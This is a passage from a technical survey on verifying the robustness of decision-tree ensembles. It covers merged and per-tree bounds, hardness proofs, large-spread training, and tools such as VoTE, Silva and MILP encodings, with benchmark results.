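The algorithm divides the trees into groups of T and lists the cliques in each group. It pairs the leaves of the first tree with those of the second, discards pairs that do not overlap, and stores the intersection of each remaining pair as a new box. It then repeats this process with the new boxes and the leaves of the next tree until it has covered the group. Each finished group acts as one larger tree, so the algorithm can merge the groups in the same way at the next level. After L levels, each group covers up to T^L original trees, and the bound is the sum of the groups' largest values.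 With L = 0, this is the per-tree bound.

If merging continues until one group remains, the bound is exact. This can take exponential time (exact verification is NP-complete for tree ensembles in general), but the algorithm can stop after any level and still give a sound bound. It improves the bound from one side only, whereas Veritas, the verifier built by Devos and colleagues, improves an upper and a lower bound together.

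Chen and colleagues also tried a faster way to use the edges, which arranges the groups in a line and finds the path with the largest total value, requiring only neighbouring leaves to overlap. Dynamic programming finds this path quickly by extending the best path to each leaf one tree at a time. On the small ensemble, the order 1, 2, 3 gives a bound of 4 without any merging, but the order 1, 3, 2 gives 7 because Trees 1 and 2 are no longer neighbours.

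### Measured speed and tightness

Chen and colleagues compared their merged bounds with mixed-integer linear programming (MILP), which optimises a linear function when some variables must be whole numbers. They scaled all features to run from 0 to 1 and measured the distance from each test input to the nearest counterexample. MILP finds this distance exactly. The merged bound gives a distance that is guaranteed to be safe, which the algorithm finds by trying ten values of ε in a binary search. In the table, tightness is the average guaranteed distance divided by the average exact distance, so 1 means the two are equal. Times are averages per input and include the whole search. The models are boosted trees with ordinary training.

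| Dataset | Trees | Depth | MILP time | Merged-bound time | Tightness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| breast-cancer | 4 | 6 | 0.012 s | 0.001 s | 0.99 |
| diabetes | 20 | 5 | 0.061 s | 0.018 s | 0.86 |
| ijcnn1 | 60 | 8 | 4.64 s | 0.101 s | 0.87 |
| covtype | 80 | 8 | 355 s | 3.39 s | 0.79 |
| webspam | 100 | 8 | 47.2 s | 0.404 s | 0.66 |
| MNIST | 200 | 8 | 367 s | 5.14 s | 1.00 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 200 | 8 | 1,150 s | 11.8 s | 0.86 |
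| HIGGS | 300 | 8 | 68 min | 1.29 s | 0.79 |
| MNIST, 2 vs. 6 | 1,000 | 4 | 23.0 s | 0.585 s | 0.81 |

The merged bound was about 3 times faster than MILP on the diabetes model and about 3,000 times faster on HIGGS. Tightness did not closely follow model size, since the loosest bound came from a model of 100 trees. On a second set of models, trained to resist perturbations, tightness ranged from 0.70 to 1.00.

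A tightness of 0.79 can leave a robust input unverified. On HIGGS, the average exact distance was 0.0028 and the average guaranteed distance was 0.0022. An input with these two distances would be robust at ε = 0.0025, but the verifier would return "unknown".

The ratios for covtype, MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and HIGGS are approximate, because Chen and colleagues ran MILP on only 50 inputs for these datasets but averaged their own method over 500. They also varied T and L across datasets. Every result includes some merging, so the table does not show how tight the plain per-tree bound would be.

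More computation improves the bound. On a 20-tree diabetes model, the bound approached the exact distance as the number of levels rose from one to six. On HIGGS, adding the dynamic-programming step raised tightness from 0.79 to 0.82 but increased the time per input from 1.29 to 22.1 seconds.

A sound but incomplete method is not necessarily fast. Chen and colleagues also tested a relaxed version of MILP that lets the whole-number variables take fractional values. On HIGGS, it took 50 minutes per input and guaranteed only about an eighth of the exact distance. On the other eight models in the table, it guaranteed roughly a fifth to a third.

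The merged bound is tight enough to give useful results on some large models. For a 200-tree MNIST model trained for robustness, it proved that 78% of test images were correctly classified and robust at ε = 0.2. This took 12.6 seconds per image, compared with about 10 minutes for MILP. The method also works on any box-shaped region. For example, one pixel can be allowed to take any value while the others stay fixed, to check whether that pixel alone can change the prediction.

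### Other ways to measure a perturbation

So far, each feature could change by up to ε regardless of the others, which is a limit on the ℓ∞ norm of the change. Other norms limit the changes jointly. The ℓ1 norm limits their total size, the ℓ2 norm limits the straight-line distance, and ℓ0, which is not strictly a norm, limits the number of features that change. Under these limits, the region of allowed inputs is generally no longer a box.

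For one tree, Wang and colleagues change only the test for whether a leaf is reachable. They move each feature of the input x to the nearest value in the leaf's box and measure the total change in the chosen norm. The leaf is reachable if this distance is at most ε. The per-tree bound then works as before, and its soundness proof still holds.

Merging needs a distance check as well as an overlap check. The input (4.5, 4.5) in the small ensemble, with an ℓ1 budget of 0.8, shows why. Raising x1 above 5 requires a change of just over 0.5 and lowers Tree 1's value from 3 to 0. Raising x2 above 5 requires a change of the same size and lowers Tree 3's value from 1 to 0. Each change fits within the budget, but together they total more than 1, so the lowest reachable output is 1. Because the two leaf boxes overlap, merging Trees 1 and 3 with only an overlap check would still give the per-tree lower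 bound of 0. Wang and colleagues also measure the distance from x to the intersection of the boxes, which rules out the combination and gives the correct value of 1.

They tested the method on five ensembles of 20 trees under the ℓ1 norm and compared its verified error, the share of test inputs that are misclassified or not proved robust, with that of exact MILP. The two matched on four datasets. On the fifth, where the task is to separate handwritten 2s from 6s, the method's verified error was 8.8% and MILP's was 8.6%. The method was about 2 to 8 times faster, but MILP took less than 0.1 seconds per input on all five, so these results are weak evidence about large ensembles.

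Wang and colleagues have a separate method for ensembles of stumps, which are trees with a single split. Stumps that test the same feature combine into one step function, so the output is a sum with one term per feature. The remaining problem is how an attacker should divide the total allowed perturbation among the features. Dynamic programming works through the features in turn and records the lowest possible output for each amount of perturbation used.

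The budget can take any real value, so the algorithm uses a grid of amounts. It rounds in the attacker's favour by allowing each feature slightly more than its share, so the result is sound but may be too pessimistic. On ensembles of 20 stumps, the verified error was at most 0.1 percentage points above the exact figure, and the method ran 40 to 120 times faster than MILP.

A proof under one norm may not hold under another. Wang and colleagues have an exact algorithm for stumps under an ℓ0 limit that runs in close to linear time. When they applied it to ensembles trained for ℓ∞ robustness and allowed changes to just one feature, the verified error was 95.6% on breast-cancer and 100% on diabetes.

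### CERBO and the reversed question

*CERBO* (Hossain, Fuad and colleagues, 2026) presents a certifier that handles XGBoost and LightGBM models of up to 1,000 trees in milliseconds. It is sound but not complete, and its guarantee differs from those above because it concerns recourse, which means that someone a model has rejected, for a loan for example, can gain approval by making a manageable change. The certifier proves that at least one such change leads to approval, whereas a safety proof has to cover every input in the region.

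The per-tree lower bound cannot prove recourse for anyone the model has rejected. Making no change is always feasible and leads to rejection, so the worst feasible outcome is a rejection. CERBO therefore shrinks the region at each tree. It picks one branch of the root that the person can still reach, chosen for its high worst-case value, and restricts the region to that branch. It then adds the smallest leaf value still reachable to a running total. If the final total is above the approval threshold, every feasible point left in the region wins approval, and CERBO recommends the nearest one.

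For example, suppose the small ensemble approves anyone with f > 2, and a person at (5.5, 6) can make changes that total at most 1. The person's current output is 0. At Tree 1, CERBO picks the branch x1 ≤ 5, which requires a change of 0.5 and adds 3. Within that branch, Tree 2 adds 0. Changing Tree 3's value would require a further change of 1, which would exceed the limit, so Tree 3 also adds 0. The total is 3, so lowering x1 to 5 gets the person approved.

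Hossain and colleagues ran the certifier on XGBoost and LightGBM models for six datasets. They allowed up to 1,000 trees but stopped training when accuracy no longer improved, so some models may have had fewer. The median time was 7.8 milliseconds per person. Every certificate in the 120 runs was correct when they checked it against the original model. However, the certifier proved recourse for only 0.1% to 23% of rejected people, depending on the model and settings, while a heuristic search found working changes for 9% to 73%.

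The search results are also proofs, because finding one permitted change and running the model on it is enough to show that a suitable change exists.

Hossain and colleagues used an exact solver to check how many rejected people had recourse under some of the models they had trained. For the models trained with CERBO, 79% did. The search found a change for 77%, and the certifier proved that one existed for 57%. In their timing runs, the exact method took 0.9 to 4.1 seconds per person, and the certifier took 0.6 to 1.9 milliseconds. The certifier is mainly meant for training, where it counts how many people have guaranteed recourse after each new tree. Hossain and colleagues do not recommend it as a replacement for search on a finished model.

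## Why is an exact answer hard for an ensemble but easy for one tree?

A single tree has at most one output per leaf, so a verifier can check them all. An ensemble can give a different output for each reachable combination of leaves, and the number of combinations can grow exponentially with the number of trees. *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers* (Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph, 2015) proves that no method is both exact and fast on every ensemble, given a standard assumption in computer science. Many ensembles are much easier than this worst case.

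### One tree takes one pass

The walk that produces the per-tree bound gives the exact maximum of a single tree over a box. Chen and colleagues use a similar walk to find the exact distance from an input to its nearest counterexample. The verifier measures the distance from the input to every leaf box that predicts a different class and returns the smallest. Under the ℓ∞ norm, the distance to a box is the largest change that any one feature needs for the input to reach the box.

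Suppose a tree first tests x1 ≤ 6. If the test is true, the tree predicts "low" for x2 ≤ 2 and "high" otherwise. If it is false, the tree predicts "low" for x2 ≤ 7 and "high" otherwise. The tree predicts "high" for the input (5, 4). To reach a "low" leaf, either x2 must fall by 2 or x1 must rise by just over 1. The prediction is therefore robust for every ε up to 1 and for no larger ε.

Each split narrows the interval of only one feature, so the verifier can update the distance in constant time as it moves down the tree. The total time is proportional to the number of nodes. Calzavara and colleagues obtained the same running time for the other ℓp norms.

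Merging an ensemble's trees into one tree lets a single pass give an exact answer for the ensemble too. For the small ensemble, the merged tree has only six leaves, one for each reachable combination of leaves from the original trees. But in general, the merged tree can be exponentially larger than the ensemble.

### Writing a logic problem as an ensemble

The hardness proof uses a class of yes-or-no problems called NP. A problem is in NP if every "yes" has evidence that a computer can check in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. An NP-complete problem is one of the hardest in NP, because a polynomial-time method for solving it would give one for every other problem in the class. Nobody has found such a method, and most computer scientists believe that none exists, a conjecture written as P ≠ NP.

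Kantchelian and colleagues ask whether a given ensemble f has any input x with f(x) > 0. This question is in NP because anyone given such an input can check it quickly by running the ensemble on it. They show that the question is also NP-complete by translating 3-SAT, a known NP-complete problem, into tree ensembles.

A 3-SAT problem is a list of clauses. Each clause contains three true-or-false variables, some of them negated, joined by "or". The question is whether some assignment of truth values makes every clause true. The translation works as follows for a list of m clauses:

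1. Create one feature for each variable. A value above 0.5 stands for "true", and any other value stands for "false".
2. Build one tree for each clause. The tree tests the clause's three variables one after another and stops as soon as one of them makes the clause true. Only one path has all three parts of the clause false.
3. Put the value −m in the leaf at the end of that path, and the value 1 in the other three leaves.

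If an assignment makes every clause true, every tree outputs 1 and f = m. If any clause is false, its tree outputs −m and the others add at most m − 1, so f is at most −1. Therefore, some input has f(x) > 0 exactly when some assignment makes every clause true.

For example, take the three clauses "a or b or c", "not a or b or not c" and "not a or not b or c". Setting all three variables to true satisfies every clause, so f = 3. Changing b to false breaks the second clause, and f becomes 1 − 3 + 1 = −1.

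The translation takes time proportional to the number of clauses, so a polynomial-time complete verifier would also solve 3-SAT in polynomial time. When checking f ≤ 0, it would return "safe" if the clauses have no solution, and otherwise a counterexample that is a solution.

Deciding whether a counterexample exists is NP-complete, so deciding whether the property holds is co-NP-complete. A counterexample is always short and quick to check, but most computer scientists believe that a "yes" answer to a co-NP-complete problem doesn't always have a short proof. If they are right, no certificate format can provide a short proof for every ensemble that satisfies the property.

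### What the proof implies

Restricting the region does not remove the hardness. Around the point where every feature equals 0.5, a box of any size above zero contains inputs for every assignment, so robustness checks with a tiny ε can be just as hard as checks of the whole space. Shallow trees do not remove it either. The trees in the proof have a depth of 3, and Wang and colleagues describe the result as applying to multiple trees of depth 2 or more. (A similar translation works at depth 2, starting from the NP-complete problem of satisfying at least a given number of two-variable clauses.)

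The proof also limits how tight a fast bound can be. On these ensembles, the per-tree bound is always m, because every tree has a leaf with the value 1, so the result for f ≤ 0 is "unknown" whether or not the clauses have a solution. A sound bound that never exceeded the true maximum by more than m would solve 3-SAT, because it would be at least m when a solution exists and at most m − 1 when none does. Unless P = NP, every polynomial-time sound bound must therefore exceed the true maximum by more than the number of trees on some ensembles.

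The trees in the proof come from logic problems, and training may rarely produce anything similar, so the proof doesn't show that ensembles trained on real data are hard to verify. Kantchelian and colleagues make this point themselves, and their experiments support it. They ran an exact solver on models trained to tell handwritten 2s from 6s. It found the nearest counterexamples for an ensemble of 1,000 boosted trees of depth 4 and for a forest of 80 trees with depths of up to 22. But it had not finished after a day on an ensemble of 1,000 boosted trees of depth 6 trained to resist attacks.

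NP-completeness concerns how the worst-case running time grows with size. It doesn't give the running time for a particular ensemble, which has to be measured.

### Trees with a single split

Ensembles of stumps are easy to check exactly under the ℓ∞ norm, because changing one feature does not reduce how far the others can change. Andriushchenko and Hein find the exact worst case by minimising each feature's step function separately and adding the results.

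This separation fails for norms such as ℓ1 and ℓ2, because the features share one perturbation budget. Wang and colleagues proved that checking robustness exactly for ensembles of stumps is NP-complete for every ℓp norm with p above 0 and below infinity. They reduce the knapsack problem to this check. In the knapsack problem, each item has a weight and a value, and the task is to decide whether some set of items has a total weight of at most C and a total value of at least D.

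Under the ℓ1 norm, the translation gives each item its own feature and stump. Raising the feature by the item's weight lowers the stump's output by the item's value. The ensemble's output starts at D, and the attacker's budget is C. To bring the output to zero, the attacker must therefore find a set of items that solves the knapsack problem. For other values of p, the required change is the p-th root of the weight, and the budget is the p-th root of C.

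Suppose the budget is 8 and three items have weights of 5, 4 and 4 and values of 7, 5 and 5. The first item gives the most value per unit of weight, but taking it leaves no room for either of the others, so the total is 7. The other two together give 10. An attacker who always takes the change with the most value per unit of weight can therefore miss an attack.

Knapsack problems are easy when the weights and the budget are small whole numbers, because dynamic programming can then solve the problem for every possible amount of budget. The hard cases need numbers with many digits. This is why Wang and colleagues' sound method for stumps, which rounds the budget to a grid, could be fast and nearly exact.

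### Two limits on the number of combinations

If each of B trees has L leaves, the search can involve as many as L^B ways to choose one leaf from each tree. A full tree of depth 10 has 1,024 leaves, so 50 such trees have 1,024⁵⁰ combinations, or about 10¹⁵⁰, which is too many for any computer to list.

The thresholds give a separate limit. If the ensemble compares feature j with tⱼ different thresholds, they divide that feature's range into tⱼ + 1 intervals. Together, the features divide the input space into at most

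(t₁ + 1) × (t₂ + 1) × … × (t_d + 1)

cells, where d is the number of features. Two inputs in the same cell give the same result in every comparison, so they reach the same leaves in every tree. With 4 features and 100 thresholds on each, there are 101⁴ cells, or about 10⁸, however many trees there are. A computer can go through that many.

The number of reachable leaf combinations cannot exceed the total number of combinations or the number of cells created by the thresholds. The small ensemble has 2³ = 8 leaf combinations. Its two thresholds on x1 and one on x2 create 3 × 2 = 6 cells, and six combinations are reachable.

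With many features, there are too many cells to check individually. For images with 784 pixels, even one threshold per pixel divides the input space into 2⁷⁸⁴ cells, or about 10²³⁶.

Chen and colleagues turned the effect of dimension into a theorem. In the notation used here, an exact check takes

min{ O(L^B), O((2BL)^d) }

time, where the O hides constant factors. The second expression comes from a limit on the number of cliques in their graph of leaves. For a fixed number of features it is polynomial in the size of the ensemble. With six features, doubling the number of trees multiplies it by 64, whereas it squares L^B. However, the power grows with d, so the result is useful only for a small number of features. Even for 25 trees with 1,024 leaves and six features, the expression is about 10²⁸, although the actual work can be far less.

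This is consistent with the hardness proof, which adds a new feature for every variable in the logic problem. An ensemble built from a problem with four variables has only 2⁴ = 16 assignments to check.

When checking robustness, a verifier can ignore thresholds outside the region being checked and features that cannot change. If the region covers a tenth of the range of each of six features, and each feature has many evenly spread thresholds, the region contains about a millionth of the cells.

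### How many combinations trained models have

Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani used VoTE to count the reachable combinations in trained models. They call each such combination, together with its box of inputs and its output, an equivalence class. They ran VoTE on a property that is always true, which forced it to go through every class.

One set of models used six input features to predict whether two vehicles on curved paths would collide. With a maximum depth of 10, the number of classes grew exponentially with the number of trees, but each new tree increased it by a smaller factor than the one before. For the larger ensembles, there were far fewer classes than leaf combinations. Boosted trees had consistently fewer classes than random forests with the same depth and number of trees.

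The other set classified MNIST digits from 784 pixels, and the growth showed no sign of slowing. VoTE could list every equivalence class for up to four trees of depth 10, but Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani stopped the five-tree run after 72 hours. Five full trees of that depth have about 10¹⁵ combinations of leaves, which would take more than 30 years to list at a million per second. The trees shared few features, so few combinations contained leaves that contradicted one another, and VoTE could discard little.

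Verifying most properties does not require listing every class in the input space. VoTE took 42 minutes to check robustness around all 3,000 test inputs for a collision-prediction forest of 25 trees with a maximum depth of 20. Each feature could change by up to 0.05, and most features ranged from 0 to 1.

Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani then trained a second forest, with the same number of trees and the same maximum depth, on data with added random noise. The same check took almost 15 hours. They found that many branches in forests trained without noise ended well before the maximum depth. The number of trees and the maximum depth can therefore be a poor guide to how hard an ensemble is to verify.

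Limiting the region made the digit models manageable too. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani allowed noise only inside a square of 5 × 5 pixels and moved the square across the image. At most 25 features could then change at once, and VoTE checked a forest of 25 trees of depth 20 on the whole test set in 26 minutes. The proof does not cover noise that affects pixels farther apart.

The effect of input dimension was clearest in checks over the whole input space. VoTE took about 2.4 hours to prove that the outputs of a boosted ensemble of 25 trees of depth 15 stay between 0 and 1 for the collision task, but it could not prove this for the boosted digit models.

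### Training trees that do not interact

Low-dimensional ensembles are easier to check partly because leaf boxes from different trees often don't overlap, which leaves fewer combinations. Calzavara and colleagues instead designed ensembles that are easy to check because reachable leaf boxes from different trees always overlap inside a robustness region. Every combination of individually reachable leaves is therefore possible, so a verifier doesn't need to list them.

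They call these large-spread ensembles. If k is the largest change an attacker can make, the condition is:

any two thresholds on the same feature in different trees are more than 2k apart.

An attacker can move a feature from xⱼ to anywhere between xⱼ − k and xⱼ + k. This interval is 2k wide, so it can contain thresholds from only one tree. Changing the feature can therefore alter the path through that tree but not through any other. Within the region, the trees depend on separate sets of features, so an attack on one does not interfere with an attack on another. Thresholds within the same tree can be arbitrarily close together.

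The small ensemble splits on x1 at 5 in Tree 1 and at 6 in Tree 2. These thresholds are 1 apart, so the ensemble is large-spread for any k below 0.5. At the input (5.2, 3) with k = 0.4, only Tree 1's output can change, and the per-tree bound of 4 is exact. At (5.5, 3) with k = 1, the region contains both thresholds, and the per-tree bound is 7 although the true maximum is 4.

The first large-spread ensembles used majority voting. For each tree, the verifier finds the smallest change to the input that produces a wrong vote. It then sorts the trees by the size of this change and combines the smallest changes until the wrong votes form a majority, which takes 51 changes for an ensemble of 101 trees. The size of the combined change is the largest of the individual sizes under ℓ∞ and their sum under ℓ1. The input is robust if the combined size is above k. For N nodes and m trees, the check takes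 O(N + m log m) time under any of the ℓp norms that Calzavara and colleagues consider.

Ordinary training does not produce such ensembles. On the paper's datasets, any two trees from an ordinary random forest broke the condition, apparently because the trees used the same important features and thresholds. The paper's training algorithm starts with more trees than it needs. It repeatedly picks the tree whose thresholds conflict with the selected trees on the fewest features, then pushes the conflicting thresholds apart by random amounts. If conflicts remain after a set number of rounds, it discards the tree. For larger ensembles, it can also divide the features into groups and train a smaller ensemble on each group.

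Some of the difficulty moves into training. Calzavara and colleagues prove that finding a large-spread subset of a given size within an existing ensemble is NP-hard, so their algorithm is a heuristic that can fail. A failure here is less serious than one during verification because it may lengthen training or reduce accuracy but cannot cause a wrong "safe" verdict. Checking that the finished ensemble meets the large-spread condition is easy.

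### Extending the method to boosted trees

Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues, in *Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles* (2024), apply the same condition to boosted trees. They modified LightGBM, a widely used boosting library, so that once a tree has used a threshold on a feature, later trees cannot use thresholds too close to it on the same feature.

Under the ℓ∞ norm, the per-tree bound is exact for a large-spread ensemble, so the simplest check, which is normally sound but not complete, is also complete here and still takes linear time.

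Under the other norms, the attacker has to divide a budget among trees whose scores change by different amounts. In an example from the paper, moving a feature by 5 raises a tree's score from 0.2 to 0.8, while a move of 1 raises it only to 0.3. The better choice depends on the other trees, as in the knapsack problem. This trade-off does not arise with majority voting because every wrong vote counts equally.

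*Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles* proves that the check is NP-hard for ℓ1, ℓ2 and the other whole-number norms, even on large-spread ensembles. The proof is a reduction from subset sum, the problem of deciding whether some numbers in a list add up to a target. In outline, each number becomes a tree, and the attacker's budget and the score needed to change the class both equal the target, so an attack succeeds only if the selected numbers add up to exactly the target.

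The theorem also includes ℓ0, but that part appears to conflict with the paper's algorithm. The algorithm fills in a table with one row per tree and one column per unit of budget. Under ℓ0, the budget is the number of features an attacker can change, so the table never needs more columns than there are features in the trees. This makes the running time polynomial, which would be impossible for an NP-hard problem unless P = NP.

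For ℓ1 and ℓ2, the algorithm multiplies the costs by a power of ten to turn them into whole numbers. The table can become very wide if the costs have many decimal places. Rounding the costs down and the budget up keeps the table small, but the check is then sound-only and may reject a robust input.

### Accuracy and verification time

The table compares ensembles of 101 trees with a maximum depth of 6 (for boosted trees, up to 64 leaves per tree). In each cell, the first figure is accuracy and the second is the share of test inputs that the ensemble classifies correctly and that are robust to ℓ∞ changes of up to k. As before, the ± comes from timeouts. The MNIST and Fashion-MNIST tasks use two classes each, REWEMA is a malware dataset, and Webspam is a spam detection dataset.

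| Dataset | k | Ordinary forest | Large-spread forest | Large-spread boosted trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.015 | 96%, 51% ± 1 | 92%, 89% | 97%, 88% |
| MNIST | 0.015 | 99%, 67% ± 5 | 99%, 94% | 99%, 99% |
| REWEMA | 0.015 | 98%, 78% | 88%, 88% | not tested |
| Webspam | 0.0006 | 94%, 81% | 85%, 82% | 97%, 96% |

Calzavara and colleagues describe the loss of accuracy as acceptable, but for the forests, whether it is acceptable depends on the task. On REWEMA, accuracy fell from 98% to 88%, and it was already down to 89% at the smallest k they tried. On MNIST, accuracy was unchanged to the nearest percentage point. Robustness increased on all four datasets, probably because thresholds that are far apart are harder for an attacker to cross in several trees at once.

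Boosting removed most of the accuracy loss. In a separate comparison, with each model tuned for accuracy, large-spread boosted models matched ordinary ones to the nearest percentage point in all nine ℓ∞ settings and lost up to 3 points under ℓ0 and ℓ1. Calzavara and colleagues suggest that later trees compensate for the restrictions on earlier ones. They did not repeat the REWEMA test with boosted models, so it is unclear whether boosting would also have helped where the forests lost the most accuracy.

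CARVE, a verification tool for large-spread forests, checked the full MNIST test set of about 4,200 images in 129 seconds at k = 0.015. Silva took 22,220 seconds on an ordinary forest of the same size and left 168 images unsolved. The comparison measures the combined effect of a different model and a different algorithm, since CARVE works only on large-spread ensembles.

For boosted trees, the corresponding special-purpose tool took 3 to 13 seconds to check 500 test inputs under ℓ∞, and 1 to 8 seconds under ℓ0 and ℓ1. Silva needed up to 57 minutes for ordinary boosted models of the same size on Fashion-MNIST. But on MNIST, Silva took 1 to 4 seconds and was at least as fast as the special-purpose tool. Calzavara and colleagues have no clear explanation for this, except that some instances of an NP-hard problem can be easy.

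Engineers must choose k before training. If they later check larger changes, adding up the worst leaves of boosted trees still gives a sound bound, but it may no longer be exact. The method also suits some local properties other than robustness. For example, Calzavara and colleagues checked that changing one easily manipulated feature of a Twitter link could not alter its spam score by more than a set amount. They checked 63,401 test links in 12 seconds, and the model was 2 points less accurate than an ordinary one.

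Large spread does not help verify an output limit over the whole input space. That region contains every tree's thresholds, so the trees can interact as they do in an ordinary ensemble, and the per-tree bound can be just as loose.

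## How do complete verifiers reach an exact answer?

A complete verifier must either find a counterexample or prove that none exists, usually without listing every reachable combination of leaves. *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* (2025) names three exact approaches: bounding the input space directly, MILP, and SMT solvers, which decide whether a logical formula containing arithmetic has a solution. Researchers have also compiled whole ensembles into decision diagrams, which are compact graphs of yes-or-no tests.

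### Bound, split and repeat

Abstraction refinement starts with a quick bound on the output, such as the per-tree bound. If the bound does not settle the property over a region, the verifier divides the region and bounds each piece. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani, in *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Formal Verification of Tree Ensembles*, added this method to VoTE, which had previously enumerated every reachable combination. On one collision-prediction forest, the change cut verification time from 27 minutes to 2 seconds.

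Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani later wrote the algorithm as a short recursive function. Its inputs are a set of trees F, which at first contains the whole ensemble, an input region and a property checker. The function works as follows:

1. Bound the ensemble's output over the region.
2. Pass the region and the bound to the property checker.
3. If the checker returns Pass, return True.
4. If the checker returns Fail, return False.
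5. If the checker returns Unsure, remove one tree from F.
6. Intersect the region with each of that tree's leaf boxes and call the function on every piece, using the trees that remain in F. Return True only if all of these calls return True.

Pass means every output within the bound is allowed, and Fail means none is. The bound contains every output the ensemble can produce in the region, so after a Fail, every input in the region is a counterexample. For robustness, the checker works out which classes could win and returns Pass if only the correct class could, Fail if the correct class could not, and Unsure otherwise.

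The bound covers the whole ensemble, including the trees that the function has removed from F. After a split on a tree, each piece lies inside one of that tree's leaf boxes, so the tree contributes a single known value. Once F is empty, every tree contributes a known value, so the bound is the exact output. That output is either allowed or not, so the checker can no longer return Unsure. Each level of recursion removes one tree from F, so the depth cannot exceed the number of trees.

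The leaf boxes of a tree cover the whole input space, so the pieces cover the whole region. If every piece passes, the property holds throughout the region. If some input x violates the property, the piece containing x can never pass, so the function keeps splitting it until the checker returns Fail, unless the function finds another counterexample first.

This argument assumes that the same outputs are allowed everywhere in the region. VoTE's checkers can also relate outputs to inputs, as in the property f(x) ≤ x1. On the small ensemble, f is 4 everywhere in the box [0, 5] × [0, 5], so the property holds at x1 = 5 but not at x1 = 2. The check could then be inconclusive even with no trees left to process, and the checker would have to search the box for a violating point.

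VoTE's recursion needs little memory because it finishes one piece before starting the next, so it stores only the chain of regions that leads to the current piece. For B trees and d features, the chain contains about 2dB numbers, regardless of how many pieces there are. With 100 trees and 784 pixels, it takes up little more than a megabyte. However, the number of pieces can still grow exponentially, and the running time grows with it.

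### The two test properties

Over the full square, the small ensemble's output has the bounds [0, 7], so the checker is unsure about f ≤ 5. VoTE takes trees in the order in which they appear in the model file, so it splits on Tree 1:

| Piece | Tree 1 | Tree 2 | Tree 3 | Bounds on f |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 ≤ 5 | 3 | 0 | 0 or 1 | [3, 4] |
| x1 > 5 | 0 | 0 or 3 | 0 or 1 | [0, 4] |

Both pieces pass, so the property holds. VoTE proved this with only three bounds, without checking the six reachable combinations separately. Three bounds were enough because VoTE bounded Tree 2 over each piece rather than over the whole square. Otherwise, the piece x1 ≤ 5 would have had an upper bound of 7 and needed another split.

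The order of the trees affects the amount of work but not the answer. If VoTE split on Tree 3 first, the upper bounds would be 7 for x2 ≤ 5 and 6 for x2 > 5. Both halves would then need a split on Tree 1, for seven bounds in total. Users can change the order by rearranging the trees in the model file. When VoTE splits a region at a node, it visits the side with fewer points first. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani chose this rule to find impossible combinations early.

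For f ≤ 3, the checker again returns Unsure for the full square. After the split on Tree 1, f has bounds of [3, 4] on the piece x1 ≤ 5, so VoTE continues with Tree 2. One of Tree 2's leaf boxes contains the whole piece, so nothing changes. Splitting on Tree 3 then gives the box x1 ≤ 5, x2 ≤ 5, where f is exactly 4. The checker returns Fail, and any point in the box, such as (2, 2), is a counterexample. VoTE can stop without examining the other half of the square.

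The published function returns only True or False. Ranzato and Zanella list the lack of counterexamples as one difference between VoTE and Silva, but Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani had described an earlier version that returned the failing box and its output.

### Silva and its completeness theorem

Silva uses a similar method to check whether all inputs in a region get the same class as an original input x. Instead of following one piece at a time, it keeps a list of boxes that together make up the region. It takes the trees in turn and, for each tree, goes through the list:

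- If the original class cannot win anywhere in a box, Silva returns the box as a set of counterexamples.
- If only the original class can win, Silva leaves the box as it is.
- Otherwise, it replaces the box with the pieces formed by the tree's leaf boxes.

Silva reports that the input is stable once the original class is the only possible winner in every box.

If Silva's scheme checked f ≤ 3 on the small ensemble, the list would contain two boxes after Tree 1 and three after Tree 2. On a large ensemble, the list can grow exponentially and fill memory. Keeping a list lets Silva choose which box to examine next, and its implementation picks the one that seems most likely to contain a counterexample. This saves time only if a counterexample exists, since a proof of stability must examine every box.

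Ranzato and Zanella prove that the method is both sound and complete. Silva works with a description a of the region, and γ(a) is the set of inputs that a describes. Their Theorem 4.5 states that if the descriptions represent every split in the forest F exactly, then for every input x and every description a,

ISSTABLEᴬ(F, a, x) ⇔ ISSTABLE(F, γ(a), x).

The left side of the equivalence is Silva's verdict, and the right side is the true answer. The left-to-right implication is soundness, and its converse is completeness.

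Boxes meet this condition for one-feature splits, because each test only shortens one side of the box. Silva's boxes can include or exclude their endpoints, which matters because x1 > 5 excludes 5. Suppose one tree gives 3 for x1 ≤ 5 and 0 otherwise, while another gives 0 for x1 ≤ 5 and 3 otherwise. Their sum f is always 3. If every box included its endpoints, the point x1 = 5 would seem to reach both leaves with value 3, for a total of 6, and the verifier would report a false counterexample to f ≤ 5.

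Boxes do not meet the condition for a split such as x1 + x2 ≤ 10. It cuts the square along a diagonal, and the smallest box around either triangle is the whole square. A verifier using boxes would still be sound, but it could not separate the two sides, so it might never prove a true property. Ranzato and Zanella suggest octagons for splits of the form ±xi ± xj ≤ k and octahedra for sums of more features.

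### Encoding an ensemble as an integer program

MILP and SMT verifiers translate the ensemble and the property into the input language of a general-purpose solver, which then performs the search.

Kantchelian and colleagues use one binary variable p for each distinct split, which is 1 if the test is true and 0 if it is false. Each leaf gets a continuous variable l between 0 and 1, which should be 1 if the input reaches the leaf and 0 otherwise. Four sets of constraints connect these variables:

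- For thresholds τ₁ < … < τ_K on the same feature, p₁ ≤ p₂ ≤ … ≤ p_K.
- In each tree, the leaf variables add up to 1.
- At the root of each tree, the leaf variables on the "true" side add up to p.
- At every other node, (sum of leaves on the "true" side) ≤ p ≤ 1 − (sum of leaves on the "false" side).

The last constraint is an inequality because an input may never pass through the node. In that case, both sums are 0 and p can take either value.

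The ensemble's output is the sum of each leaf variable times its leaf value. The leaf variables do not have to be declared as integers, so the solver has fewer variables to branch on. This works because once every split variable is 0 or 1, the constraints force the variable for the leaf on the input's path to 1 in each tree and all the others to 0. The encoding also avoids "big-M" constraints, which use a very large constant to switch a condition on or off and often give loose bounds.

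In the small ensemble, let p₅ and p₆ stand for x1 ≤ 5 and x1 ≤ 6, and let q₅ stand for x2 ≤ 5. Each tree has only a root and two leaves, so the leaf variables can be replaced by split variables:

f = 3p₅ + 3(1 − p₆) + q₅, with p₅ ≤ p₆.

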